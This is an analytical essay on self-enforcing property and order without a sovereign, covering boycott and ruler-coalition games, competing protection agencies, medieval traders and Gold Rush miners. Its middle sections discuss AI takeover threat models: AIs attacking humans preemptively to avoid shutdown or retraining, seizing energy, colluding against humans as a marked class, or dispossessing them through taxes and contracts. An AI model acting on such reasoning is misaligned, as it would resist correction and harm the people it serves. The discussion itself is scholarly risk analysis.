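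The answer also shouldn't depend on who applies the rules, so a buyer can't appoint itself judge. The process has to be open, because buyers with unusual needs will join only if they can argue their case. The rules also have to last, because a buyer who joins a boycott today gets its reward over many years, whereas a seller only needs to know the rules for the current delivery.

Much of this reasoning is informal. The proof assumes that the rules are public and stable. Hadfield and Weingast show that clear rules are sufficient for the boycott, but they don't work out how ambiguous the rules could be before it failed. They also wonder whether a state that relied entirely on its own force would keep to such rules, since it would not have to persuade anyone to help with enforcement.

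### Reasons to join a boycott

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a boycott needs both of the two buyers, which makes it easier to explain why they cooperate. If there were fifty buyers and a boycott needed only thirty, each buyer could hope that enough others would join. The paper leaves this case open, but Hadfield and Weingast expect boycotts to survive in groups small enough that one member's absence would shake the others' confidence.

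Milgrom and colleagues instead rely on the threat that a merchant who trades with a cheat he should be boycotting will be boycotted himself, as will anyone who fails to punish that merchant, and so on. This is an equilibrium, but Hadfield and Weingast object that it is hard to give anyone a reason to follow it other than the expectation that everyone else will.

Boycotts can also become harder to maintain as they grow. In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) give the example of merchants who boycott a prince for robbing one of them. Once most merchants have left, the prince values the few who might still come so highly that they can believe his promise not to rob them, which tempts them to return. The last outsiders still trading with A could likewise expect very good treatment.

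Some boycotts are in the boycotters' own interest. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, observes that nobody has to force you to avoid a known thief or cheat. But refusing to deal with people because they give nothing to charity is a sacrifice, since they make as good customers as anyone else.

When agent A robs a weaker agent, B, outsiders might boycott A out of self-interest or charity. They have a selfish reason to avoid A if it robs anyone it can. But if A robs only agents that are too weak to hurt it, and has always paid its stronger partners, those partners learn little about their own risk from the attack on B, and a boycott on B's behalf is closer to charity.

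The rules may not protect the weak. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer whose help the other two don't need for an effective boycott. If the two belong to an elite and the third is a peasant, rules that protect only the elite can be stable. The rules have to cover the peasant if the boycott can't work without him, for instance because chance decides which two of the three buyers the seller can sell to next. B's 190 units of outside protection are therefore secure only if the outsiders gain something by including B.

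### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, had already studied how a ruler can exploit this problem. In his model, a ruler can take wealth from either of two groups, here called the merchants and the farmers. If both groups challenge the ruler, he loses power, so he isn't a sovereign in the strict sense. If only one group challenges him, it fails and ends up worse off than if it had not tried.

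In a hypothetical example, each group earns 8 a year, the ruler can take 3 from one of them, and joining a challenge costs a group 1.

| | Ruler takes and keeps | Merchants | Farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler robs nobody | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler robs farmers, nobody challenges | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Ruler robs farmers, only farmers challenge | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Ruler tries to rob farmers, both groups challenge | 0, and he falls | 7 | 7 |
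| Ruler robs farmers and pays merchants 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

If they play only once, the merchants get 8 by staying out and 7 by helping, so they stay out. The farmers expect this and put up with the robbery, because challenging the ruler alone would leave them with 4.

Over many years, the groups can protect each other. Merchants who desert the farmers save 1, but they lose the farmers' help if the ruler robs them next. With a discount factor of 0.95, losing 3 in every later year would be equivalent to losing 57 today. The ruler robs neither group as long as each expects the other to join a challenge.

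The repeated game also has an equilibrium in which the ruler robs the farmers every year and shares the proceeds with the merchants. If he pays the merchants 1, they earn 9, compared with 8 if he robbed nobody. The merchants don't want to change this arrangement and the farmers can't change it without them, so it is as self-enforcing as mutual protection would have been.

This is the most worrying result in these models for an unequal society. Repeated dealing helped protect B in the boycott example, but here it gives the merchants a steady income from the farmers' losses. The example even assumes that the ruler needs to fear both groups equally. If the merchants could remove him on their own, they would not need the farmers' help, and he could rob the farmers without paying anyone.

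Weingast argues that citizens find it difficult to coordinate against a ruler on their own because their positions differ. If the ruler attacks farmers, for example, merchants would have to treat it as an attack on themselves, and the ruler can pay them not to. Citizens need a focal point, such as a constitution, that settles in advance which of the ruler's acts call for a joint response. Hadfield and Weingast add that such focal points typically emerge in a crisis.

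### Enforcers for hire

Agents who don't want to rely on boycotts or revolts could pay specialists to use force for them. *Polycentric enforcement* is enforcement by several independent bodies, none of which has final authority. In the early 1970s, the economists Murray Rothbard and David Friedman each described a society in which all law was enforced this way. People would subscribe to competing protection agencies, and the agencies would usually settle their clients' disputes peacefully because fighting is expensive.

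Cowen and Sutter describe a dispute between two such agencies, Able and Baker. A client of Able accuses a client of Baker of violating her rights. Each agency can press its client's case, by force if necessary, or back down. Each would lose more in a fight than the case is worth, so one presses and the other backs down, as in the hawk-dove game.

Either outcome is peaceful, but if Able backs down, the victim gets nothing. Cowen and Sutter expect the stronger agency to get its way over repeated disputes, whoever was in the right. Clients will leave the agency that keeps backing down and join one that wins, so the market becomes more concentrated. An arbitrator could decide each case on the evidence, but the ruling would have an effect only if the agencies followed it, and ignoring it remains an equilibrium.

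The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that competition between protection agencies would end in a state. As Powell and Stringham summarise *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), one agency eventually becomes dominant. It may then stop rivals from enforcing the law if it regards them as a risk to its clients, provided that it compensates the people affected by protecting them too. A minimal state emerges without anyone intending it and, in Nozick's view, without violating anyone's rights. But the compensation is a moral requirement, and a dominant agency with no rivals left could keep its monopoly without providing it.

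Tyler Cowen, Sutter's co-author, had earlier argued that a state could return even if no single agency was dominant. Agencies that arbitrate each other's disputes form a network, and clients avoid an agency whose decisions the rest ignore. To keep the peace, the network has to be able to punish an agency that rejects its rulings. Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994) points out that the network could use the same power against an agency that refuses to join a cartel. The members could then divide the territory and collect taxes.

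Friedman had defended his position in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen, he thought the network would not have to punish outlaws, because an agency that settled every dispute by violence would lose its customers. Friedman also thought there would be too many agencies for them to collude. Econlib, an economics website, gives the usual form of this reply, which is that three firms might merge into a monopoly but ten thousand would not.

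Cowen rejected both points. He argued that an outlaw agency might attract customers by promising never to hand them over for trial. He also noted that the many police forces and local governments that exist today still collude, so the number of agencies matters less than the number of bodies that can give a final ruling. If there were too many agencies to organise a cartel, he added, there would also be too many to punish renegades.

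Caplan thinks a network of agencies could be strong enough to keep the peace but too weak to run a cartel. Each agency avoids a violent outlaw in its own interest, since dealing with one could get its employees killed. But an agency that boycotts a rival for undercutting the cartel gives up profitable business for the good of the industry.

In Caplan's account, a network's strength depends largely on how much its members need it. A single bank could hardly launch a credit card, so a card network has great power over its members. A professional association has little power, and tenured professors might ignore it. Caplan expects protection agencies to form weak networks, because most crime is local and the agencies can earn money from patrols and guard duty without the network's approval. *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (Caplan and Stringham 2003) restates the argument as a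 distinction between cooperation that is self-enforcing and cooperation that isn't.

Cowen and Sutter accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but reply that arbitration is itself much more complicated than agreeing to drive on the right. The agencies have to choose members, rules and arbitrators, and expel anyone who defies a ruling. If they can do this, they can also refuse to arbitrate with a new agency, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. Young Guns then has to fight over every dispute or keep backing down, and either would hurt its business.

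Able might prefer to make its own peace with Young Guns, but it would then risk expulsion from the network, and its clients might move to an agency that stood firm. Cowen and Sutter conclude that a network member, unlike a member of a price cartel, may gain nothing by defecting. This seems a good answer to Caplan, because it makes shutting out newcomers self-interested too. Cowen and Sutter concede that the agencies would find it harder to fix prices, at least until some of them managed to impose taxes.

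The clients of Young Guns also suffer, because nobody can bring their complaints before the network's arbitrators. Similarly, a group of strong agents could settle disputes among themselves in an orderly way without hearing complaints from outsiders.

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Robin Hanson (2000) agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers, and with Caplan that the networks might be weak. He still thought collusion was a serious concern, so he proposed private law subject to antitrust regulation. But to break up a cartel of protection agencies, a regulator would need enough force to overcome all of them together, which would make it close to a sovereign.

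## Arguments over very large gaps in capability

In the models of repeated dealing, a weak agent can be safe if a stronger one needs its trade, or needs others who would side with the weak agent. Some philosophers went further and held that justice, including respect for property, exists only between parties who are roughly equal. Writers on AI discuss the problem because humans may one day be the weak party. Nobody has seen such a large gap in capability between parties who can talk to each other, so both debates rely on thought experiments, analogies and simple games.

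### Justice between unequals

Hobbes based his case for a sovereign on equality. He argued that even the weakest man can kill the strongest. In the chapter of *Leviathan* on the kingdom of God, he also considered what would follow if people were not equal. He wrote that people gave up the right to rule everyone else only because none of them was strong enough to succeed, and that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule the rest at his own discretion. Hobbes used this to explain God's authority, which he derived from God's power rather than from God's having made us.

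In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us, or even make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing. This follows from his account of property as a habit of mutual restraint, because creatures that can't take our goods have no restraint to offer. Being rational wouldn't help them, because they could understand a promise but couldn't make anyone keep it.

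Hume thought that animals are in this position, but that women could escape it. Men in many countries had denied women all property, and he believed that men everywhere were strong enough to enforce this if they stuck together. But he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" and win a share in men's rights. This suggests that weaker parties may not need to match the strength of stronger ones to gain rights if they can divide them.

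The philosopher David Gauthier gave the modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from the bargains self-interested people would strike. He accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside such a morality, because others don't gain by cooperating with them.

Gauthier argued that the strong can't simply dictate terms. He told a story about masters who spend a great deal on guarding their slaves. To save money, they free the slaves in return for a promise to keep serving. Once the guards have gone, the former slaves stop serving, because only the threat of force had made the bargain attractive. Gauthier concluded that people have reason to keep an agreement only if it doesn't build on gains from earlier coercion. This protects the weak when the strong want willing service, but masters with very cheap guards would have no reason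 to offer the bargain.

Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people normally think justice matters most when power is very unequal, so a theory in which justice stops applying in those cases is mistaken. Allen Buchanan, in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), pointed out that whether someone can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. A person who can't read may be able to contribute in a farming economy but not in one based on clerical work. The choice between those economies is itself a question of justice, and a theory that extends justice only to contributors can't settle it.

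Barry's objection is about what the strong owe the weak, so a selfish AI could accept it and still take the data centre. Buchanan's point is also relevant to what the strong will do, because AIs that shape the economy will influence whether humans have anything to offer.

### Whether humans would still have something to trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company will want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. An AI that can plan would expect this and try to disempower humans first. Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as another, with these payoffs (the AIs' comes first):

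| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking here means trying to disempower the other side permanently. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

A treaty wouldn't help, because if either side broke it, there would be no court left to hear the case. A right not to be deleted would help only under favourable assumptions. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that has this right and submits to working for humans gets a payoff of 1,500, compared with 1,000 from fighting. If fighting were worth 1,600 to the AI, it would fight anyway. Humans also can't credibly promise to keep respecting the right as AIs become more capable.

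Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them and each one is small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every such exchange, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking, so both do best to keep trading as long as each expects the other to. Human courts enforce the individual contracts, but no authority enforces the wider peace, so it has to be self-enforcing.

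Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But for most discount factors, no number of exchanges is enough. With a factor of 0.99 per exchange, even endless trade is worth only 300, and reaching 5,000 takes a factor of at least 0.9994. If the two sides trade daily, that corresponds to about 0.80 a year, which a fairly impatient agent could meet, but hardly any agent could meet it if they trade once a year.

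The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real attacker would presumably keep its earlier profits. In that case past trade doesn't affect the decision, and even a perfectly patient AI attacks once it expects fewer than 1,667 further exchanges, so peace today depends on how long it expects humans to remain useful.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. An AI that thinks humans are as likely to attack as to trade needs future trade worth more than 6,000 before it will risk trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, while humans can still exploit AIs at will. Sacrificing that advantage would signal that humans intend to trade.

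Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to sell to AIs that do every job better, because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that a producer should specialise in whatever it gives up least to make. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though he takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use all its chips for more valuable work.

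The arrangement depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself and, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage shows that trading with someone is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than robbing them. The lawyer would rather hire the accountant than do her own taxes, but she might gain even more by taking his house. On this argument, humans are safe only if their work is worth more to AIs than the land, power and materials AIs could seize by attacking, minus the losses from fighting.

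Those losses may be large. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives both more than 40% is better for both. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95%, they can expect 76% from a war and humans can expect 4%. Some peaceful splits are still better for both, but they leave humans with between 4% and 24%. Since humans now own nearly everything, even the best of these splits for humans would mean handing over about three quarters of it.

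Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that AIs would still lose a lot by attacking humans, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. But their main claim covers only moderately powerful AIs. If an AI could win while losing almost nothing and has no use for human labour, they write that "we are dead either way", whether or not it has rights.

### One law for everyone

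Humans who have nothing to sell need some other protection. In a 2009 argument for caring more about law than about values, Hanson compares them to someone choosing a country to retire in. She won't be looking for work, so it hardly matters whether the locals want her skills. She wants them to leave her savings alone, which they can do without sharing her outlook on life. Hanson thinks we will all be in her position once robots are vastly more capable than people. The economy would then be so rich that even a modest income from savings should buy a comfortable life.

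His condition is that the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It objects that two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. People similarly left dodos out of their agreements, and until fairly recently they left out humans from other cultures too. A retiree is protected partly because the people she lives among expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs don't expect to become human.

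One argument that the same law would continue to apply to all agents treats law as a pledge by a large group to side with whoever is attacked. If a strong agent robs a weak one, the rest of the group, which is collectively stronger than the robber, turns on it. The weak agent's protection depends on how hard it would be to assemble a majority that wants to break the pledge, not on the agent's own strength.

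A plot among strong agents could be very hard to organize if there are many of them. The plotter has to approach the others one at a time, and any of them may report it to the rest. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. If the plotter needs one accomplice, as it would in a group of three, its chance of avoiding a report is 95%. If it needs fifty, the chance is about 8%. So having only a few AIs might be more dangerous than having a wide capability gap between humans and AIs.

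But the plotter needs secrecy only if it fears that the others will side with the victim. An obvious dividing line between robbers and victims, such as the one between AIs and humans, could remove that fear. Each AI might expect the others to join an attack on humans, which would make joining safe. An AI could then openly propose robbing "the humans", whereas a proposal to rob an arbitrary tenth of all agents would alarm everyone who heard it.

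Supporters of the pledge therefore want to blur the line between humans and AIs. They favor many kinds of AI, people who have merged with machines, and friendships and business ties between humans and AIs. They would also avoid separate laws for the two groups. This is awkward for Salib and Goldstein, who would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, reproduce and keep their affairs private. Such limits might keep AIs from becoming too powerful, but they would also write that line into law.

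### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reason for AIs to leave humans alone even if humans do no work and live off land and shares. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi allows that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere, because every owner would fear being next. People who fear losing what they make also stop working and investing, so even an owner who felt safe would find less to buy.

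On this account, AIs that own property would reason the same way about robbing humans, and wouldn't need human feelings to do so. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers, who have the same instincts as everyone else, often forced good hunters to share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused. He concludes that secure property comes from the need to coordinate rather than from human nature.

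Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921 as an example of the damage that expropriation does. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. There was also a civil war at the time, so the policy wasn't the only cause. And the Bolsheviks took from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain, whereas taking from people who produce nothing would reduce output only if it frightened the people who do produce.

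Assadi recognises that AIs might settle on a focal point other than property for everyone, and he discusses three. One is property for a single superintelligence, which would have no other agents to alarm. This could happen if one AI improved itself fast enough to leave all others behind. A common model of such a takeoff depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If this number is above 1, progress speeds itself up. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that the number for AI has been above 1 recently. But during a takeoff, the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate all their own data, so he put the chance of a takeoff at only 5–10% in his essay, last edited in January 2026.

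AIs might also reserve property rights for agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal, because they hide information from each other and can't bind their future selves. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a back door in it. He adds that agents already differ widely in sophistication. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people, yet it doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. That example is weak, because a court would stop Amazon if it tried.

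Humans do take what they like from ants, but Assadi cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argued that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. If we could, we might hire them to clean pipes. Hobbes likewise thought that covenants with animals were impossible because animals don't understand speech. This explains why we don't trade with ants, but being able to communicate doesn't give the stronger side a reason to want a deal. Hume's creatures were rational enough to accept an offer, and he still thought they would own nothing.

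The remaining alternative is property for AIs only. Assadi points out that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that future conflicts might just as easily set one mixed group of humans and AIs against another. He thinks denying AIs rights would itself make the line between AIs and humans stand out, and he notes that slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people, whatever those people had done.

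### How much fear the precedent has to create

A small example shows roughly how much the AIs would have to fear later losses to refrain from robbing humans. Suppose that 100 equal AIs and humanity share total wealth of 1,000, and that the AIs can rob humans without a fight and split the proceeds. Each AI would then have 10. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth joins in unless the robbery raises its own risk of later losing everything by more than a certain amount.

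| Humans' share of wealth | Each AI's wealth before | Each AI's wealth after | Added risk needed to deter an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | over 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | over 10% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 10 | over 1% |

The fear of being next therefore protects a small human share much better than a large one. This is encouraging for a distant future in which humans own a small part of a very large economy, but less so for the years before that, because humans start out owning nearly everything.

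The timing of the threat also matters. Suppose humans hold 10% and an AI is certain to be robbed in its turn. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the AI still gains by joining if its turn is at least 22 years away.

These figures leave out the losses from fighting and the damage to investment, both of which would favour restraint. They also depend on an assumed value for the added risk, and the whole dispute is about how large that risk would be.

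### When the victims are a marked class

The robbery of Alaska would alarm people in Ohio because nothing important sets Alaskans apart from them. If the victims all share a feature that the onlookers lack, as in the example of the hen and her eggs in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, the onlookers have much less to fear. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggests dividing agents instead by whether they do useful work. AIs that work could cut off everyone who doesn't and feel quite safe.

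Assadi answers that working AIs may not stay useful. Newer models will replace them, and by then the older ones will have savings, as humans do. Every AI that expects to become obsolete therefore has a reason to object to a rule that AIs may rob anyone who is no longer useful. He adds that AIs might want to retire, though his argument doesn't depend on this.

A robbery of humans would be consistent with three different rules, and much depends on which one the AIs watching infer. If the rule is "rob humans", no AI is at risk. If it is "rob the useless", most AIs are at risk eventually. If it is "rob the weak", all but the strongest are at risk now. AIs that wanted to rob humans would have a strong reason to insist that the rule was only "rob humans", and the others would have to decide whether to believe them.

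Precedents frighten agents that have to predict each other's behaviour from the past, and Assadi says his conclusion holds only if AIs still do this. They may not need to if they can inspect each other's minds or, as the If Anyone Builds It supplement also suggests, redesign themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy. Humans would be left out because they couldn't tell an honest design for a mind from one made to cheat them.

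Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque, even to themselves. That is a fair description of current networks, but it's a weak basis for confidence about much more capable AIs. However, if inspection showed that a strong AI would rob anyone who could no longer resist, weaker AIs would have more reason to fear it than any precedent could give them. Inspection removes the protection for humans only if the robbers really intend to rob no one but humans.

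Filan also asks why people aren't already worried about the precedent they set by killing pigs. If fear of stronger agents restrained the strong, humans who expect powerful AIs should be treating weaker animals well. Assadi replies that most people haven't considered the connection, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He also says that animals don't themselves respect a rule against killing. Filan's answer, which seems right to me in substance, is that the precedent argument depends on what the robber fears from someone stronger, not on what the victim gives in return.

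### Weaker AIs facing stronger ones

Filan imagines an economy in which the strongest AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. If the strongest AIs rob humans, the weaker ones may conclude that they are next. Assadi suggests in the AXRP interview that the weaker AIs might then strike or demand higher wages, and the strongest AIs could lose more than they gained from the robbery.

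A strike is a serious threat only if the strikers are hard to replace. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them. By contrast, the people of the other 49 states could take Alaska's land, but they couldn't quickly use it to make more people. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs might wreck their own computers before losing them, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the strongest AIs would have to rebuild what they had destroyed. Both replies depend on what the weaker AIs can do or damage, so they hardly apply to an AI that is both obsolete and defenceless.

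Weaker AIs may also be easy to single out. A model's generation or size could serve as a dividing line just as well as being human does. The strongest AIs would fear the precedent only if they expected something stronger to overtake them. They might not expect this if they could keep upgrading themselves or decide which successors get built. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design an AI for upgrades from the start, which nobody did for the human brain.

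The strongest AIs could also buy the weaker ones' support with a share of what they took from humans, as the ruler in Weingast's game pays one group to tolerate the robbery of another. Refusing would make the weaker AIs safer only if enough of them refused.

Filan wonders what would happen if each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing something from humans. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does it is about 63%. Assadi agrees that one seizure could set off others, but he hopes that AIs would police each other to protect the system. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

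### Losing property lawfully

AIs could also dispossess humans without breaking any rule. Suppose a plot of land supports one household but would earn 100 a year as a site for servers. A tax of 50 a year on every such plot applies equally to all owners. An AI that runs servers there pays the tax and keeps 50, while a household with no other income has to sell. At an interest rate of 5%, the land would sell for about 1,000 instead of the 2,000 it would bring without the tax, and a tax of 100 would reduce the price to zero.

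This is a problem for the precedent argument, because a general tax need not frighten anyone who can afford it. Productive AIs would keep working and investing, and they could honestly say they had robbed nobody. Assadi's Alaskan example assumes that a lawful seizure would alarm other owners as much as theft would. That is plausible when the law singles out one state, but much less so when it applies to everyone and only the idle can't pay.

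Defenders of property reply that humans could hold shares in the whole economy, whose value might grow faster than any land tax. The shares would help until they were taxed too. Defenders also say that AIs that taxed idle owners out of existence would risk the same treatment later. This is the earlier argument about the fear of being next, and it is again weaker if the AIs that set the taxes don't expect to live off their savings.

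A far more capable AI might also use contracts, persuading people to sign away what they own in deals that a court would uphold. Ordinary law protects children by letting them cancel most of their contracts, but this protection requires a court run by somebody more competent than the child. Even AIs that wished humanity well might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when they took over. In that case, particular owners would lose, though humans as a whole might not.

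Salib and Goldstein also consider the reverse of the tax problem, in which human governments tax AIs so heavily that their rights become worthless. They doubt this would happen, because few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants who can't vote that heavily. A ruinous tax would drive away the trade that made those groups worth protecting. But humans living on old savings would have no trade to withdraw.

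## The historical record of merchants, miners and whalers

People have sometimes faced the situation these models describe, in which the parties are about equally strong, have something worth stealing, and cannot count on a court. Economists usually cite Jewish merchants in the medieval Mediterranean, traders at the Champagne fairs, gold miners in California and whalers on the high seas. Other scholars have since reexamined the documents and often found that courts were more available than the first accounts suggested.

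### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents overseas. A merchant in Egypt might send pepper to Sicily, where an agent would sell it and send back the money. The merchant couldn't see what the pepper fetched, so the agent could lie about the price, neglect the sale or keep everything.

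Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders formed a "coalition" based on reputation, in which an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the others' business. In his model, merchants who weren't cheated also have a selfish reason to join the boycott, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent earns 1 a year, has a discount factor of 0.95 and could steal 10. Each year there is a 10% chance that his job ends for some outside reason, such as a shift in trade. An agent with a good name then finds another merchant, so his future earnings are worth 19 and he stays honest. A known cheat expects nobody else to hire him, which reduces the value of his future earnings to about 5.9, and he steals. A merchant would have to pay him about 1.7 a year to keep him honest, compared with 0.53 for an agent with a good name.

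Merchants therefore have a financial reason to avoid the cheat, even if they don't care about his victim and nobody would punish them for hiring him. But he is expensive to hire only if everyone expects everyone else to shun him, so the boycott depends on merchants expecting it. If they expect only the victim's close associates to shun him, other merchants have no financial reason to do so. Greif thinks Genoese merchants in the twelfth century were in this second position and relied more on courts.

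His evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain God's name. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about known traders. Most are letters, and only 26 are court documents. People deposited them haphazardly, so no trader's correspondence is complete.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, discusses five disputes in the traders' letters. In one, rumours spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained that a former business associate was now ashamed to receive his letters. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, Abūn cleared his name but still had trouble finding partners.

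In another dispute, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people became hostile and that his debtors withheld payment. A third trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold another man's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the owner, although the law didn't require it and he was planning to do less business with him. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his reputation with everyone else.

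Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates. In their reading, Abūn's accusers spoke in a court, and the hostility to Yaḥyā came after a power of attorney arrived.

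Greif replies that the word translated as "court" in Abūn's letter is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered. Yaḥyā's accuser had already appealed to a court several times without result, and now threatened to denounce him to Jewish communities "in east and west". In the studies that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, Greif also finds only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers contain too little evidence of litigation to measure how common it was.

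Greif accepts that the traders used courts, which he says made cheating public, helped to define it and registered agreements. Hadfield and Weingast's model gives a similar role to an institution that classifies conduct but punishes nobody. Greif seems to me to have the better case on the individual letters, since the merchants who shunned Abūn and withheld Yaḥyā's money were not parties to the original disputes. But we can't tell from the letters whether reputation alone would have been enough. Even in Yaḥyā's case, people turned on him after a legal document reached town.

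### The Champagne fairs

The Champagne fairs took place six times a year in four towns in what is now north-eastern France. For much of the thirteenth century they were the centre of European trade. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth and wool there, and Italians sold spices and luxuries. Many sales were on short-term credit, so a buyer could leave with the cloth and never pay.

Milgrom and colleagues used the Champagne fairs to illustrate their private judge, who keeps records but has no police. They concluded that trade had grown "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found a great deal of state enforcement. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and foreign merchants could bring cases in most of them. By the 1220s at the latest, officials called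 fair-wardens also held a court throughout each fair, where merchants could register contracts and creditors could complain. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people.

The counts also protected merchants on the road. After a French nobleman seized goods in 1149 from merchants travelling to the fairs, the count offered to help the regent of France march against him.

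Merchants did have some choice of court. Town charters of 1252 and 1268 let foreigners at the Provins fairs take their cases to the mayor instead of the count's officials, and a priory had jurisdiction over the town for the first week of the autumn fair. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged fair judgments, because court fees were the towns' only regular income. The arrangement resembles polycentric enforcement, except that all these courts were under a count who could settle the matter by force.

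The count had less force to use beyond his own borders, and there he threatened to exclude merchants from the fairs. When people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, he threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation. Some forty years later, the wardens threatened to exclude all citizens of Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant from Ypres. These were boycotts, but a ruler organised them, and they put pressure on governments by threatening people who had done nothing wrong.

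The fairs are therefore poor evidence that merchants could enforce contracts without a state, though this does not affect the logic of the private-judge model. They are better evidence of why a ruler might serve merchants well, because the counts earned a large income from the fairs and would have lost it if merchants stopped coming. Ogilvie adds in *Medieval Champagne Fairs* that the fairs flourished while rulers offered these services to everyone, and that trade moved elsewhere once rulers favoured privileged groups.

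### Mining claims in California

James Marshall found gold at a Californian sawmill on 24 January 1848. Less than three weeks later, the military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican mining laws without replacing them. Umbeck (1977) recounts in *The California Gold Rush* that Mason could hardly have enforced new ones. Soldiers earned $7 a month while miners made about $20 a day, so the soldiers deserted. Congress did not give miners a legal right to their claims until 1866. By the end of 1849, California had about 107,000 people, and nearly every miner carried a gun.

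At first miners had no claims to respect. Four or five men might dig within a circle six feet across, and when someone struck gold, others soon joined him. This changed as the diggings filled up. By 1849 miners generally understood that a tool left in a hole meant its owner was coming back. They then began to hold meetings, where they elected a chairman and voted on rules for their district. A typical early claim was 10 to 15 feet square. A miner had to keep working it, and if he stayed away for more than a few days, anyone could take it over. If he followed the rules, the others would help him drive off intruders.

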